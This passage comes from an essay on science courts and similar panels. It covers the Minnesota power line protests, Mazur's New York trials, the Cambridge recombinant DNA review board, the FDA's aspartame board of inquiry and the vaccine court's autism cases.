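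The farmers' reversal is harder to explain, because a health finding could have mattered even without a moratorium. In late January the cooperatives repeated a promise to correct any hazard, even by lowering the voltage or taking the line down. Crews put up the last tower in September 1978, and the line did not enter commercial service until August 1979, so a court convened in January could have reported before then. But no finding about electric fields would have helped a farmer who objected to a tower in his field, while a halt to construction would have helped him at once. MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy* describes a December newsletter in which the protesters called for both a moratorium and a science court. When they could have only the court, those who met at Lowry turned it down.

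The farmers also had reason to distrust Perpich, who was offering them the science court. On 5 January, twelve days before the meeting about case managers, he authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to the county where the protests were worst. Time's *Minnesota farmers resist the march of the tall towers* describes an effigy of a trooper hanging outside the Lowry town hall and farmers inside talking bitterly about the governor's "redcoats". The task force had assumed that each side of a dispute would be organised enough to bid for the job of arguing its case, but nobody could make an agreement on behalf of all the farmers. At least four separate groups had gone to court over the corridor, and one set of opponents could accept terms that another rejected a month later.

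The two sides did agree on one piece of joint fact-finding. On 25 January the opponents accepted the cooperatives' offer to fly seven or eight people to the Pacific coast, and another seven or eight to Canada, to talk to people who lived near similar lines.

### What the failure meant

Wellstone and the physicist Barry Casper wrote about the episode in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1978. Jurs places them among the critics who took it as proof that the concept itself was a failure and would never work. Casper had earlier objected to separating facts from what is at stake, and the Minnesota dispute fits that objection because the farmers would not discuss the line's hazards separately from its construction. However, Casper was not a detached observer, since he ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary with Alice Tripp, a farmer arrested during the protests. Tripp's *Farmers Topple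 Towers* (1980) puts their share of the vote at 20%.

In December, Kantrowitz replied in the same journal that Minnesota had only threatened to use the procedure and so had not tested it. Other defenders said the dispute had gone too far before anyone proposed a hearing.

Banks took a position between these two. He had helped write a 1977 analysis of the health effects of high-voltage lines, and that November a newspaper published his opinion piece on the proposed court under a headline calling it "a good idea". By 1980 he had concluded that a science court would be useful when scientists themselves disagree about a narrow regulatory question, but not as a way to resolve a conflict that has already reached the public. His conclusion deserves more weight than Casper's or Kantrowitz's because it went against his earlier hopes.

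Kantrowitz was right that the episode doesn't show whether a panel of scientists would have made a sound finding about the line. But the science court had no power to summon anyone, so it had to get both sides to come voluntarily, and it failed to do that. Banks's explanation also fits the dates. In the spring of 1977, construction had stopped, the courts had not ruled, and both sides were at least talking to a mediator. By the winter, the cooperatives had won in court and protesters were scuffling with police.

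Kantrowitz also claimed two successes from the same years, which Jurs recounts. He said the threat of a science court had brought the parties in a dispute over routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50 together to discuss its merits, and that professional societies then changed their official recommendation. He also said that the federal agency that preceded the Department of Energy had successfully used a science court to evaluate competing designs for fusion reactors.

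The breast-screening claim is weak. Kantrowitz would not count Minnesota as a failure because the procedure had only been threatened there, but he counted a threat as a success in the screening case. Medical societies also change their advice for many reasons, so crediting the threat requires knowing what they would have done without it. The fusion case sounds closer to a real use. It may have gone more smoothly than Minnesota because a single agency was choosing between technical proposals and controlled the money, which gave the competing teams a strong reason to attend.

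### Written claims in New York

New York State had its own dispute over whether the 60-hertz fields around high-voltage alternating-current lines were a health hazard. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse said they were. Other scientists, who supported the lines, disagreed. Mazur, who taught at Syracuse University, contacted the leading figures on both sides and found that in three years of controversy they had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never communicated directly about their disagreements.

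Mazur acted as referee and tried out the opening steps of the task force's procedure. He asked Becker and Marino for a list of their factual claims and sent it to the scientists on the other side, who replied that the claims were vague and impossible to test. Becker and Marino rewrote the list to meet these criticisms, and the opposing scientists generally thought the new version stated the disputed facts much better. They suggested more refinements, but Mazur stopped there because he thought he had already shown that the factual issues could be isolated.

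In an invented example, "Fields from power lines are harmful" is revised to "Rats kept for a month in a field of a stated strength gain less weight than rats kept outside it." The original claim is hard to test because it gives no dose, duration or illness. The revised claim can be checked in a laboratory, and a critic can say which part of it he doubts. It is also much narrower, so someone who accepts it has not yet conceded anything about a family living beside a line.

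In Mazur's account, one side discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position, and some disagreements disappeared once the claims were made less extreme or more specific. This left a short list of questions that nobody had the data to answer. The exchange had no judges, audience or cross-examination, and it ended while the supporters of the lines still wanted changes. It shows that two hostile groups of scientists could agree on what they were arguing about. It shows less about how much they still disagreed, because the opposing scientists approved the wording of the claims without accepting them as true. Marino, at least, seems to have still liked the idea, since Jon Cavicchi's bibliography of the science court lists his 1985 article *We Need a Science Court*.

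### Hearings at universities and at the World Bank

Kantrowitz came closer to a full hearing. He ran several at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They covered the illnesses at Love Canal and, at Dartmouth, the feasibility of the Reagan administration's missile shield.

Mazur describes the university hearings on Love Canal and the missile shield as closer to a college seminar than a trial. Nobody tried to follow formal court procedure, but the organisers added a few rules from the science court, above all that speakers could not argue about policy. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and most of them apparently found it a valuable education. Mazur says that each hearing worked well in its university setting, judging by whether people kept to the rules and learned something. He does not name the people who argued, report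 a finding on either topic, or say whether the hearings got the science right.

University exercises like the one at Dartmouth are also an easy test, because a professor who loses the argument doesn't lose a permit or a farm. Jurs mentions a similar exercise at the University of Washington, on growth hormones for cattle, which the *Seattle Times* covered in 1991.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by atomic scientists, organised a science court to advise the World Bank on a policy related to global warming. It disappointed at least one participant, the geographer Robert Kates, who had thought Kantrowitz's early proposals "interesting, novel, and worth trying". In a letter to *The Scientist* answering a 1998 article by Kantrowitz, Kates wrote that he had come away "much discouraged" and complained of the court's litigious, adversarial nature.

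### Mazur's four lessons

In 1993 Mazur drew four lessons from the New York exchange and the university hearings. He was a proponent and had refereed the exchange he describes in most detail. None of the trials had a control, such as a second group of scientists who spent the same time on the same dispute without the procedure. His lessons therefore rest on the impressions of people who wanted the experiment to go well.

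Mazur was most confident that facts and policy could be separated, and he called the objection that they couldn't a red herring. The trials support a modest version of his claim, since a referee can keep a seminar to a factual question such as the one about illness at Love Canal. But answering that question yes or no requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Suppose a survey finds more illness near the canal than elsewhere, and chance alone would produce a difference that large one time in ten. A researcher who follows the usual convention of one in twenty will say the survey hasn't shown an effect, but a parent may reasonably think the evidence is enough. Choosing between them depends on whether it would be worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one, so the factual answer involves a value judgement. A court could avoid this by reporting the numbers without a yes-or-no answer.

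The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive science courts, but she argues in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that scientific claims cannot be debated apart from their policy context. The Minnesota dispute gives her view some support, because the farmers' interest in a hearing depended on what would happen to the power line while the hearing took place.

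His claim that opposed experts disagree less than they think has better evidence behind it, even without a control. The two sides in New York had never compared their positions point by point, and when they did, one of them found that it had been arguing against something its opponents did not believe. This had not come out in the regulatory hearings, where both sides were witnesses. That suggests the written exchange of claims resolves much of the disagreement and that a courtroom may add little. But some of the agreement came from making claims less extreme. If Becker and Marino dropped a sweeping claim because they no longer believed it, the dispute had shrunk, but if they dropped it because they couldn't phrase it in a testable way, they might have gone on believing it and saying it to the newspapers. To tell which had happened, a referee would have to ask both sides about the original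 claims again afterwards.

The third lesson was Mazur's reason for dropping the judges, that the questions left at the end were always unanswerable, usually for lack of data. But deciding that a question is unanswerable is itself a judgment. The organisers made that judgment in these trials, and Mazur only assumed that independent judges would agree. When scientists won't admit that a question is beyond them, as in Weinberg's radiation dispute, someone else needs to say so. Judges could also give more than a yes or no, for example by finding that existing studies make a large effect unlikely but leave a small one possible, which a regulator could use.

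Data that is missing during a dispute may become available later. Decades after the Minnesota protests, Frank Jossi reported for the energy news site Canary Media that science has "all but ruled out" the most persistent health claims about transmission lines. He also reported that a county judge in the state made utilities buy a farm beside a new line because of the owners' "subjective concerns". Better evidence had answered most of the scientific question, but the conflict over land continued.

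Mazur also wrote that in every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted the hearing and the side winning it had to be prodded into taking part. He took this to mean that such disputes are mainly political. He also noticed a parallel in patent law, where a company with a doubtful patent may prefer an ordinary judge to an expert arbitrator who would see the patent's weakness. This suggests a different explanation, that a side might avoid a hearing because its evidence is poor, whether or not it is winning. In most disputes, it would be hard for an outsider to tell which explanation was right.

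The Minnesota dispute fits Mazur's pattern until December 1977. The farmers had lost in the state supreme court and wanted the hearing, and the cooperatives had won and refused. Then the cooperatives agreed and the farmers backed out, which the pattern does not predict. Each side seems to have considered what it would gain or lose while the hearing was under way. The cooperatives could keep building, so they gave up little by agreeing, while the farmers would get no relief. A governor with the power to stop construction until the judges reported could have given both sides a reason to attend, since the farmers would have had their pause and the cooperatives could have ended it only by taking part.

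## The Cambridge citizens' board on recombinant DNA, 1976–1977

The Minnesota farmers could not get anyone with the authority to halt work on the power line to do so while experts argued about it, but the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a similar pause in 1976. For about six months, Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held off from genetic experiments that some of their own professors considered dangerous, while a board of residents questioned scientists from both sides. The board is the closest precedent for lay people judging a disputed catastrophic risk from a new technology.

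### Recombinant DNA and the fears about it

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from more than one organism. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with an enzyme that leaves sticky ends, so they could join a piece of, say, frog DNA to a small loop of bacterial DNA and copy it inside a bacterium. They usually used *E. coli*, which grows fast and was well known to geneticists, but also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes the main fear, that an altered laboratory strain would come into contact with related strains in people's intestines and cause a new disease. Critics worried especially about "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers inserted random fragments of a whole genome without knowing what they did. Supporters replied that the laboratory strain, K-12, could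 probably no longer live outside a laboratory. They also expected the research to lead to cheaper insulin and crops that make their own fertiliser.

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford University about Berg's plan to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg called off the experiment. In 1974 leading researchers suspended some kinds of work, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most such research, turned their agreement into guidelines. These graded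 laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms, and graded the organisms by how unlikely they were to survive outside.

Almost everyone at the Asilomar meeting was an expert. Roger Dworkin, one of four lawyers invited, called it an "expert town meeting". The most vocal opponents of the research refused to come and sent an open letter asking for direct public involvement. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, thought their absence mattered because an agreement reached without them could not silence their criticism. A year after the meeting, that criticism reached Cambridge.

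### The council hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment grade. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, it advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section in February 1976. The notice mentioned renovating rooms but not recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and one said he would move his office if it went ahead. Barbara Ackerman, a city councillor, heard about the plan at a university meeting and told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

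The council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (Distillations, 2025) includes recordings. Vellucci asked for an absolute guarantee that there was no possible risk. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist whose work was at stake, answered that no such experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne said the chance was extraordinarily low, lower than the risk of crossing a street, and Clem told him he had not answered the question.

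Clem was right, because he had asked about a plan for accidents and received a probability that he could not check. He later said he had realized early on that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the guidelines had come about. He asked Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH, whether people with a stake in an activity should also regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the laboratory, compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

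Vellucci said that since Nobel laureates disagreed with each other, he would side with those who objected. A city that followed this rule consistently would stop any research that had one eminent critic, however weak the critic's evidence. Vellucci proposed a two-year halt to all recombinant DNA work, but on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium only on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also decided to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and it later extended the moratorium by three months.

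### Who sat on the board

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In his letter of 6 August 1976 to the council, he explained why he had rejected two other designs (Sullivan, 1976). He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would become a contest for the neutral votes. A board of biologists would fail, he thought, because the dispute was among biologists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a view. Talbott made the same objection to the science court's judges that year. The task force responded by looking for judges in neighbouring fields, while Sullivan did without expertise in the subject.

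An anniversary article by Cambridge Day (2026) gives the board seven members, but Sullivan's letter lists nine. The chairman, Francis Comunale, was also the city's health commissioner, whom the board was supposed to advise, so he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, four men and four women: a doctor, a nurse who was also a social worker, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor who was in business, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, associate director of a programme on urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University. The former mayor, Daniel Hayes, later became chairman.

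None of the board members had done biological research, but John Brusch, the doctor, was a certified specialist in infectious diseases, and Krimsky was a philosopher of science. Without them, the board might have had more trouble recognising a weak answer.

Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. He authorized it to hire consultants, subject to his approval, and to ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees. The members could therefore look for information that neither side had chosen to present.

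### How the board heard the dispute

Krimsky described the board's work in comments printed in *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). Bob Park and Scott Thacher belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists who had campaigned against the laboratory. They write that the board met "biweekly" for over four months and heard 75 hours of testimony. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* also gives 75 hours, from at least 35 people, and adds 25 hours of deliberation. Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week, which works out at roughly three hours a meeting. "Biweekly" can also mean every two weeks, but those meetings would have had to last about eleven hours each to total 100 hours.

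The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute, describes the board cross-examining experts for and against. Neither Krimsky nor Park and Thacher mentions a session in which the opposed scientists questioned each other. On this evidence, the board was more like a jury that asks its own questions than Kantrowitz's court, in which each side's advocate would attack the other's claims. This matters for finding technical errors, because a nurse or an engineer has to work out from the answers which assumption in an argument is weakest, whereas a rival biologist already knows.

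Even so, the board found some weak assumptions. Krimsky wrote that many claims that the research was risk-free did not rest on hard data. Supporters argued from analogy, deduced conclusions about particular organisms from evolutionary theory, and extrapolated from a few results. Some members pointed out that a test done under ideal conditions might not predict what happens in a working laboratory. Noticing this did not require training in biology, since engineers face the same problem when they put a design into use.

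Nobody had the data to replace these claims with better ones, so the board turned them into requirements. Scientists who said that the weakened host bacteria could not survive in people would have to check laboratory workers' intestines for the bacteria, and those who said that their cultures were pure would have to test the cultures.

### The recommendation and the ordinance

On 21 December 1976 the board reported its unanimous conclusion that P3 research could go ahead in Cambridge under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's attempt at a total ban failed on 7 February 1977. The council then passed nearly all of the board's proposals 9–0, with Vellucci in favour.

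The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made compliance with the federal guidelines a legal duty. It also added requirements of its own:

- Experiments in a P3 laboratory had to use a host certified at the level called EK2 or higher, meaning a strain weakened so that it was unlikely to survive outside.
- Institutions had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
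- They had to try, as far as the technology allowed, to detect host bacteria surviving in their workers, and to investigate and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider approved by the city's health board.
- A new city Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.

The city banned anything that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with an EK2 host. If the NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change. A violation carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

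Park and Thacher call the requirements significantly stricter than the federal ones, while The Harvard Crimson's retrospective calls them only slightly more stringent. The text of the requirements supports a view between these two. The ban on the most hazardous work had little effect on Harvard, which had planned a P3 laboratory. But the EK2 rule did restrict experiments, and the fines gave the city a power over the universities that the NIH guidelines had not given it. The board devised few of the safeguards itself. Hayes told the Crimson that the board had taken them from the reports of other groups that had studied the research. The board's contribution was to choose among existing precautions and argue for imposing them.

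The board also asked the federal government to do what no city could: extend the guidelines to industry, pay for health monitoring, and keep a national registry of workers so that researchers could trace diseases that took years to appear. Krimsky said the board had noticed that the federal guidelines concentrated on short-term risks.

### Science or conduct

George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, had supported efforts to ban the research. Time's *Doomsday* reported that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was calling such critics "kooks" and "incompetents". Wald nevertheless said that the review board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist on the other side, also praised the board. Wald's praise is better evidence that the hearing was fair, because the board had recommended against what he wanted.

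The board's fairness to both sides does not show that its members understood the biology. Krimsky called the report above all a statement against elitism and self-regulation, that is, a judgement on how scientists had behaved. The board wrote that decisions about hazardous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". A sceptic could say that the board, like Clem, judged the process because it could not judge the risk.

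In this dispute, though, the risk depended partly on how laboratory workers behaved. An epidemic required a harmful organism, an escape from the laboratory, survival in a human body and spread from person to person. Biologists had to judge whether a given piece of DNA would make a bacterium harmful, but its escape depended largely on whether people followed procedures. King testified that people in MIT's laboratories got sick, and he recalled telling the council that they poured salmonella down the drain. Peterson quotes Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, as saying that most early recombinant DNA researchers had very little microbiological training and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. A technician can testify about such habits, and a lay board can assess the testimony.

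Judging people by their conduct has a weakness, since a person with a stake in a claim may still be right. Ptashne wanted his laboratory, and as far as anyone can now tell, he was right that the danger was very low. A board that discounted everything he said because of his interest would have reached a worse conclusion. The Cambridge board instead accepted that the work could proceed and rejected only the assurance that the federal guidelines were more than enough.

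### Whether the universities had an advantage

Harvard and MIT campaigned with more money and more scientists than their opponents. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on DNA, told the Crimson that they set up counters in the street and showed council representatives the laboratories. Cambridge Day says that the researchers had the "more polished argument" in the end and that existing data supported them.

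The advantage was smaller than it might have been elsewhere. The opponents included Wald, King and Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, who were as well qualified as the scientists they criticized. Park and Thacher thought this made the difference, since the board could see that experts disagreed and could ask one about another's claims. They also credited the way Sullivan had picked the members, and doubted that other cities could count on officials to do the same. A town without two major universities would have trouble finding such well-qualified critics.

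This case cannot show how much polished presentation mattered, because the side with more resources also seems to have been right about the danger. Testing that would require a dispute in which the side with fewer resources had the better evidence. Krimsky's complaint about extrapolation from a few results suggests that Cambridge Day's remark about the data partly reflects hindsight.

Park and Thacher's main criticism was that the board did not ask who would profit from genetic engineering and what other ways of fighting disease it might displace. They thought the board had taken a moderate position because no organised public movement pushed it further. Their criticism concerns the scope of the inquiry as much as its conclusions. Sullivan had limited the inquiry to public health, and the board admitted that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond its charge.

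### The hazard in hindsight

In June 1977, four months after the ordinance, most of the molecular biologists at a scientific conference said publicly that earlier warnings, some of them their own, had been exaggerated. They were angry at the prospect of federal regulation, which gave them a reason to play down the risks. The later record is better evidence. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombination research in the fifty years since, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge alone.

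A risky decision can turn out well, but after half a century of experiments in thousands of laboratories, it is hard to believe that the feared epidemic was likely. Only eight other cities and two states passed laws of their own, so most laboratories worked without local or state rules and still caused no known disaster. Cambridge's extra safeguards therefore probably prevented little. It is harder to say whether the federal guidelines prevented anything, because so much of the early work followed them.

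The board's most serious omission may have been a danger that neither side emphasised. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did recombinant DNA research in Gilbert's group, told the Crimson that the fear was "overblown and under blown at the same time". He said the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored the chance that someone would deliberately engineer a dangerous organism. A hearing built around two sides can easily miss a risk that both overlook, and the science court's list of agreed facts would have had the same weakness.

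### Conditions instead of a probability

The board never estimated the chance of an epidemic, and the council did not need it to. Under Kantrowitz's rules, judges would have reported that this chance was unknown, perhaps with findings on smaller questions such as how long K-12 survives in the gut, but they could not have recommended a policy. The Cambridge board could, and members who disagreed about how likely an escape was could still agree that P3 work should use weakened bacteria and that the workers should be monitored.

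This worked because the precautions were a small burden compared with the expected benefits of the research, and because they would reduce the danger whether it was large or small. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped to write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that they "turned out to be pretty easy to follow". The council also had leverage. Researchers could not start P3 work until the council decided, and it might have banned the work, so both sides had a reason to take part. The delay hurt the scientists, but it was temporary. The Economist's *One city's concern* put it at seven months.

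The approach is less reassuring to someone who fears an irreversible accident. Monitoring workers for illness helps if the first infection is small and treatable, but not much if the first escape is already an epidemic, which was what the most worried critics had in mind. For them the weakened bacteria were the only safeguard that counted, and the case for those rested on the scientists' evidence that the bacteria would die. The board still had to judge the science, but it had reduced how much depended on that judgement.

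The universities also got the answer they wanted. They kept to the moratorium, which suggests they respected the process, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a permanent refusal or moved the work to a town with no ordinance. The board could decide only what Cambridge would allow, and moving the work would not have protected the city from an epidemic that started elsewhere.

Even there, the agreement covered a particular kind of work. The argument started again in 1980, when Biogen, with Gilbert on its board, planned a plant in East Cambridge. *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans* (1980) quotes Mary Nicolaro, apparently the former member of the citizens' board whose name Sullivan spelled Nicoloro, saying that every mother in the neighbourhood was frightened. Krimsky asked for a licensing system because he saw no mandatory rules for this work outside the universities. The 1977 ordinance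 covered "all recombinant DNA experiments", but much of its enforcement depended on the universities' safety committees, and it was unclear whether factory production counted as an experiment. The city eventually wrote stricter rules for companies, and Biogen opened there in 1983.

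## Three expert panels that gave verdicts: aspartame, vaccines and the origin of COVID-19

The Cambridge board never had to say how likely an epidemic was, because the council could act on a list of conditions. Other panels have had to rule on the disputed fact itself. In 1980 three scientists decided whether an American company had shown that aspartame was safe. In 2009 and 2010 officials of a special court decided whether vaccines had caused children's autism, and in 2024 two paid judges decided whether the COVID-19 virus had come from a laboratory. None of these panels followed Kantrowitz's design exactly, but each heard experts or advocates from opposing sides.

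### Aspartame and the Public Board of Inquiry

Aspartame is about 180 times as sweet as sugar and consists mainly of two amino acids, phenylalanine and aspartic acid, which people also eat in ordinary protein. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for some foods in July 1974 at the request of its maker, G. D. Searle. The objectors were John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis who had studied the toxic effects of amino acids on animals' brains, and James Turner, a lawyer who also acted for a consumer group. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA appoint a Public Board of Inquiry of three qualified scientists from outside the agency. According to the FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), the commissioner's final decision in the case, the agency had never used this procedure before.

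An FDA timeline dates the proposal for a board to December 1974, but the hearing did not begin until January 1980. An early audit had raised doubts about the authenticity of data from Searle's animal experiments, so the FDA suspended its approval of aspartame in 1975. The agency then audited three of the 15 most important studies itself and gave the other 12 to a group of university pathologists, who took over two years and filed a 1,062-page report. The auditors concluded that all 15 studies were authentic. The audit was slow, but three scientists listening to testimony for three days could not have checked laboratory records themselves. Without it, the two sides would probably have argued about whether the data were authentic instead of what they showed.

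Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated candidates, and the acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain researcher at MIT; Peter Lampert, the head of pathology at the University of California, San Diego; and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. They worked in fields close to the dispute, much as Kantrowitz's task force had wanted for its judges. None was a statistician, although the argument about tumours depended on counts of rats that had them.

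The FDA asked the board whether aspartame, alone or with the flavouring glutamate, might contribute to brain damage, mental retardation or hormonal disturbance, and whether it might cause brain tumours in rats. Olney had raised the tumour question late, and the commissioner at the time added it although the Bureau disagreed with him. The FDA also asked whether to allow aspartame and with what labels, a policy question that a science court would have refused.

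Federal law required Searle to prove that aspartame was safe, so the objectors did not have to prove that it was harmful. Safety meant a "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that the intended use would do no harm. If the evidence fell in a grey area between safe and unsafe, the sweetener might have to stay off the market until someone did more tests. The FDA generally treated an additive that caused cancer at any dose as unsafe. The board therefore did not have to use rat studies to estimate what a small dose would do to a person, which would have caused much trouble in a science court on saccharin.

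The board heard testimony from 30 January to 1 February 1980, mostly from Olney, Searle and the Bureau. It sided with Searle on brain damage, and the evidence was strong because researchers could measure the relevant quantities in people. Sustained high levels of phenylalanine in the blood can cause intellectual disability, especially before birth. The board set the danger level for a pregnant woman at 50 micromoles per decilitre, against a normal range of 6 to 12. When adults swallowed more aspartame at once than 99% of users would eat in a day, their level rose from 6 to 11. To reach 50, a 60-kilogram adult would have to take 600 tablets or 24 litres of sweetened drink at a single sitting. For aspartic acid, the board used a threshold from infant mice, the most sensitive animals tested. People who took six times the 99th-percentile daily dose of aspartame stayed well below it.

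The evidence on tumours was much less clear, because it depended on how many rats of this strain get brain tumours without eating aspartame. Published studies gave rates of 0.7% or less. In Searle's studies, 7 of the 356 rats that ate no aspartame had brain tumours, or about 2%, when the published rates would predict two or three at most. The board thought this gap too large for Searle's main rat studies to be good evidence of safety. In one study it also saw signs that tumours became more common with higher doses and appeared earlier. In October 1980 it concluded that the data did not rule out a risk, withdrew the approval and asked for more animal tests.

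Olney, Searle and the Bureau all filed objections to the parts of the decision that went against them. The new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, made the final decision in July 1981. He adopted the board's findings on brain damage but overruled it on tumours and approved aspartame. He pointed to National Cancer Institute figures, presented at the hearing, on untreated rats of the same strain, from the same supplier and kept by the same laboratory as Searle's. Of these 368 rats, 8 had tumours, a rate of 2.2%, almost exactly that of Searle's controls. Hayes argued that studies are more likely to miss tumours than to report ones that aren't there, so he gave less weight to the low published rates. He also thought that the apparent effect of dose depended largely on one very early, unusual tumour that aspartame probably had not caused, and that the board's finding about earlier onset rested partly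 on factual errors. A new Japanese study in another strain of rat also looked negative, though the parties to the hearing had not had a chance to criticise it.

The cancer institute's figures are a good answer to the board's main argument. The control rats did not eat the sweetener, so their high tumour rate meant either that these rats naturally had more tumours than the published studies suggested or that something was wrong with the experiment. The institute's figures make a high natural rate much more likely.

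Even so, other scientists who saw the data disagreed with Hayes. UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) reported that three statisticians on a six-member team advising the commissioner did not think Searle had shown safety with reasonable certainty. One of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. The disagreement was partly about the rat data and presumably also about how much doubt "reasonable certainty" allows, which more expertise in tumours would not settle. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had adequately followed its process, but it left open whether Hayes read the data correctly.

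The hearing also failed to catch an error. In its written decision, the board compared aspartame with a four-ounce hamburger, which it thought contained 4,000 milligrams of phenylalanine because a Searle witness had testified to that figure. Hayes's decision corrected it to about 1,150 milligrams for a cooked hamburger. The error did not change the result, but it went into the board's decision even though Olney had every reason to challenge a number that made aspartame look harmless.

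Later evidence has not confirmed the board's suspicion about brain tumours. IATP, an advocacy group, says that a 1996 paper suggested a link between aspartame and a recent rise in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and that the FDA refused to appoint an independent board to investigate. Two trends rising together cannot show that aspartame caused the tumours, because other things changed in the same years, including how well doctors detected tumours. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic in 2023, but on limited evidence about liver cancer. The board's request for more tests was reasonable under the law in 1980, though Hayes was probably right about the rat studies.

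### Vaccines and autism in the vaccine court

Claims that vaccines cause autism went through a no-fault programme that Congress set up in 1986 to compensate people injured by vaccines, using a tax on each dose. Special masters, officials of the US Court of Federal Claims, hear the claims without a jury. They are lawyers rather than scientists, but they routinely listen to medical experts disagree.

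By mid-2008 parents had filed more than 5,300 claims that vaccines might have caused their children's autism, FindLaw reported, citing CNN. The court could not hold thousands of separate trials, so it grouped the claims into the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. The families' lawyers put forward two theories, with three test cases for each. The first was that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism in combination with other vaccines that contained thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The second was that thimerosal alone caused it.

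The first test case, heard in June 2007, concerned a girl named Michelle Cedillo. According to the summary of the claim in Law Journal Newsletters (2009), she developed a high fever and bowel trouble in the week after her MMR vaccination, soon lost speech and other abilities, and was diagnosed with autism in 1997. In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2009), Special Master George Hastings had to decide whether thimerosal could damage the immune system and whether MMR could cause autism and bowel disease. Her parents' lawyers argued that the mercury in thimerosal had weakened her immune system, which allowed the measles virus from the vaccine to survive in her body and harm her.

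Experts could test each step separately. The families relied heavily on a Dublin laboratory that had reported measles virus in the gut tissue of autistic children, including Michelle. Stephen Bustin, a specialist in the technique the laboratory used, testified for the government that these results came from contamination. The measles virus carries its genes as RNA, which the technique can detect only after it has been copied into DNA. The laboratory got positive results even when it skipped the copying, so it must have been detecting stray DNA instead of measles virus. The government's experts also cited large studies that had found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children, and one of them pointed to signs of autism in home videos of Michelle from before her MMR vaccination.

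The families had to show that a vaccine was more likely than not (over 50%) to have caused the injury, rather than meet a scientific standard of proof. On 12 February 2009 Hastings found that the Cedillos had not shown this for any of their claims. Two other special masters ruled the same day against the families of William Yates Hazlehurst and Colten Snyder. The three wrote separate decisions on largely the same general evidence, which comes close to testing whether several panels would agree on one case. The test is weaker than it might be because all three were lawyers who held the same post in the same court.

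On 12 March 2010, the special masters of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims also rejected the theory that thimerosal alone causes autism. One of them, Denise Vowell, reasoned that for the theory to be true, the tiny amounts of mercury that reach the brain from vaccines would have to do devastating harm that much larger amounts from other sources do not. This argument is hard to answer, since people also take in mercury from food.

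The Cedillos appealed, arguing in part that the court should not have heard Bustin because their lawyers had not seen the laboratory records behind his conclusions. The complaint was reasonable, since cross-examination does little if only one side can look at the data. But Left Brain Right Brain, an autism blog, noted that both Hastings and the judge who first reviewed his decision had said the Cedillos would have lost even without Bustin's evidence. The federal appeals court upheld the decision in August 2010. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) pointed out that the court decided the appeal on the facts of Michelle's case and did not reject the theory for every child.

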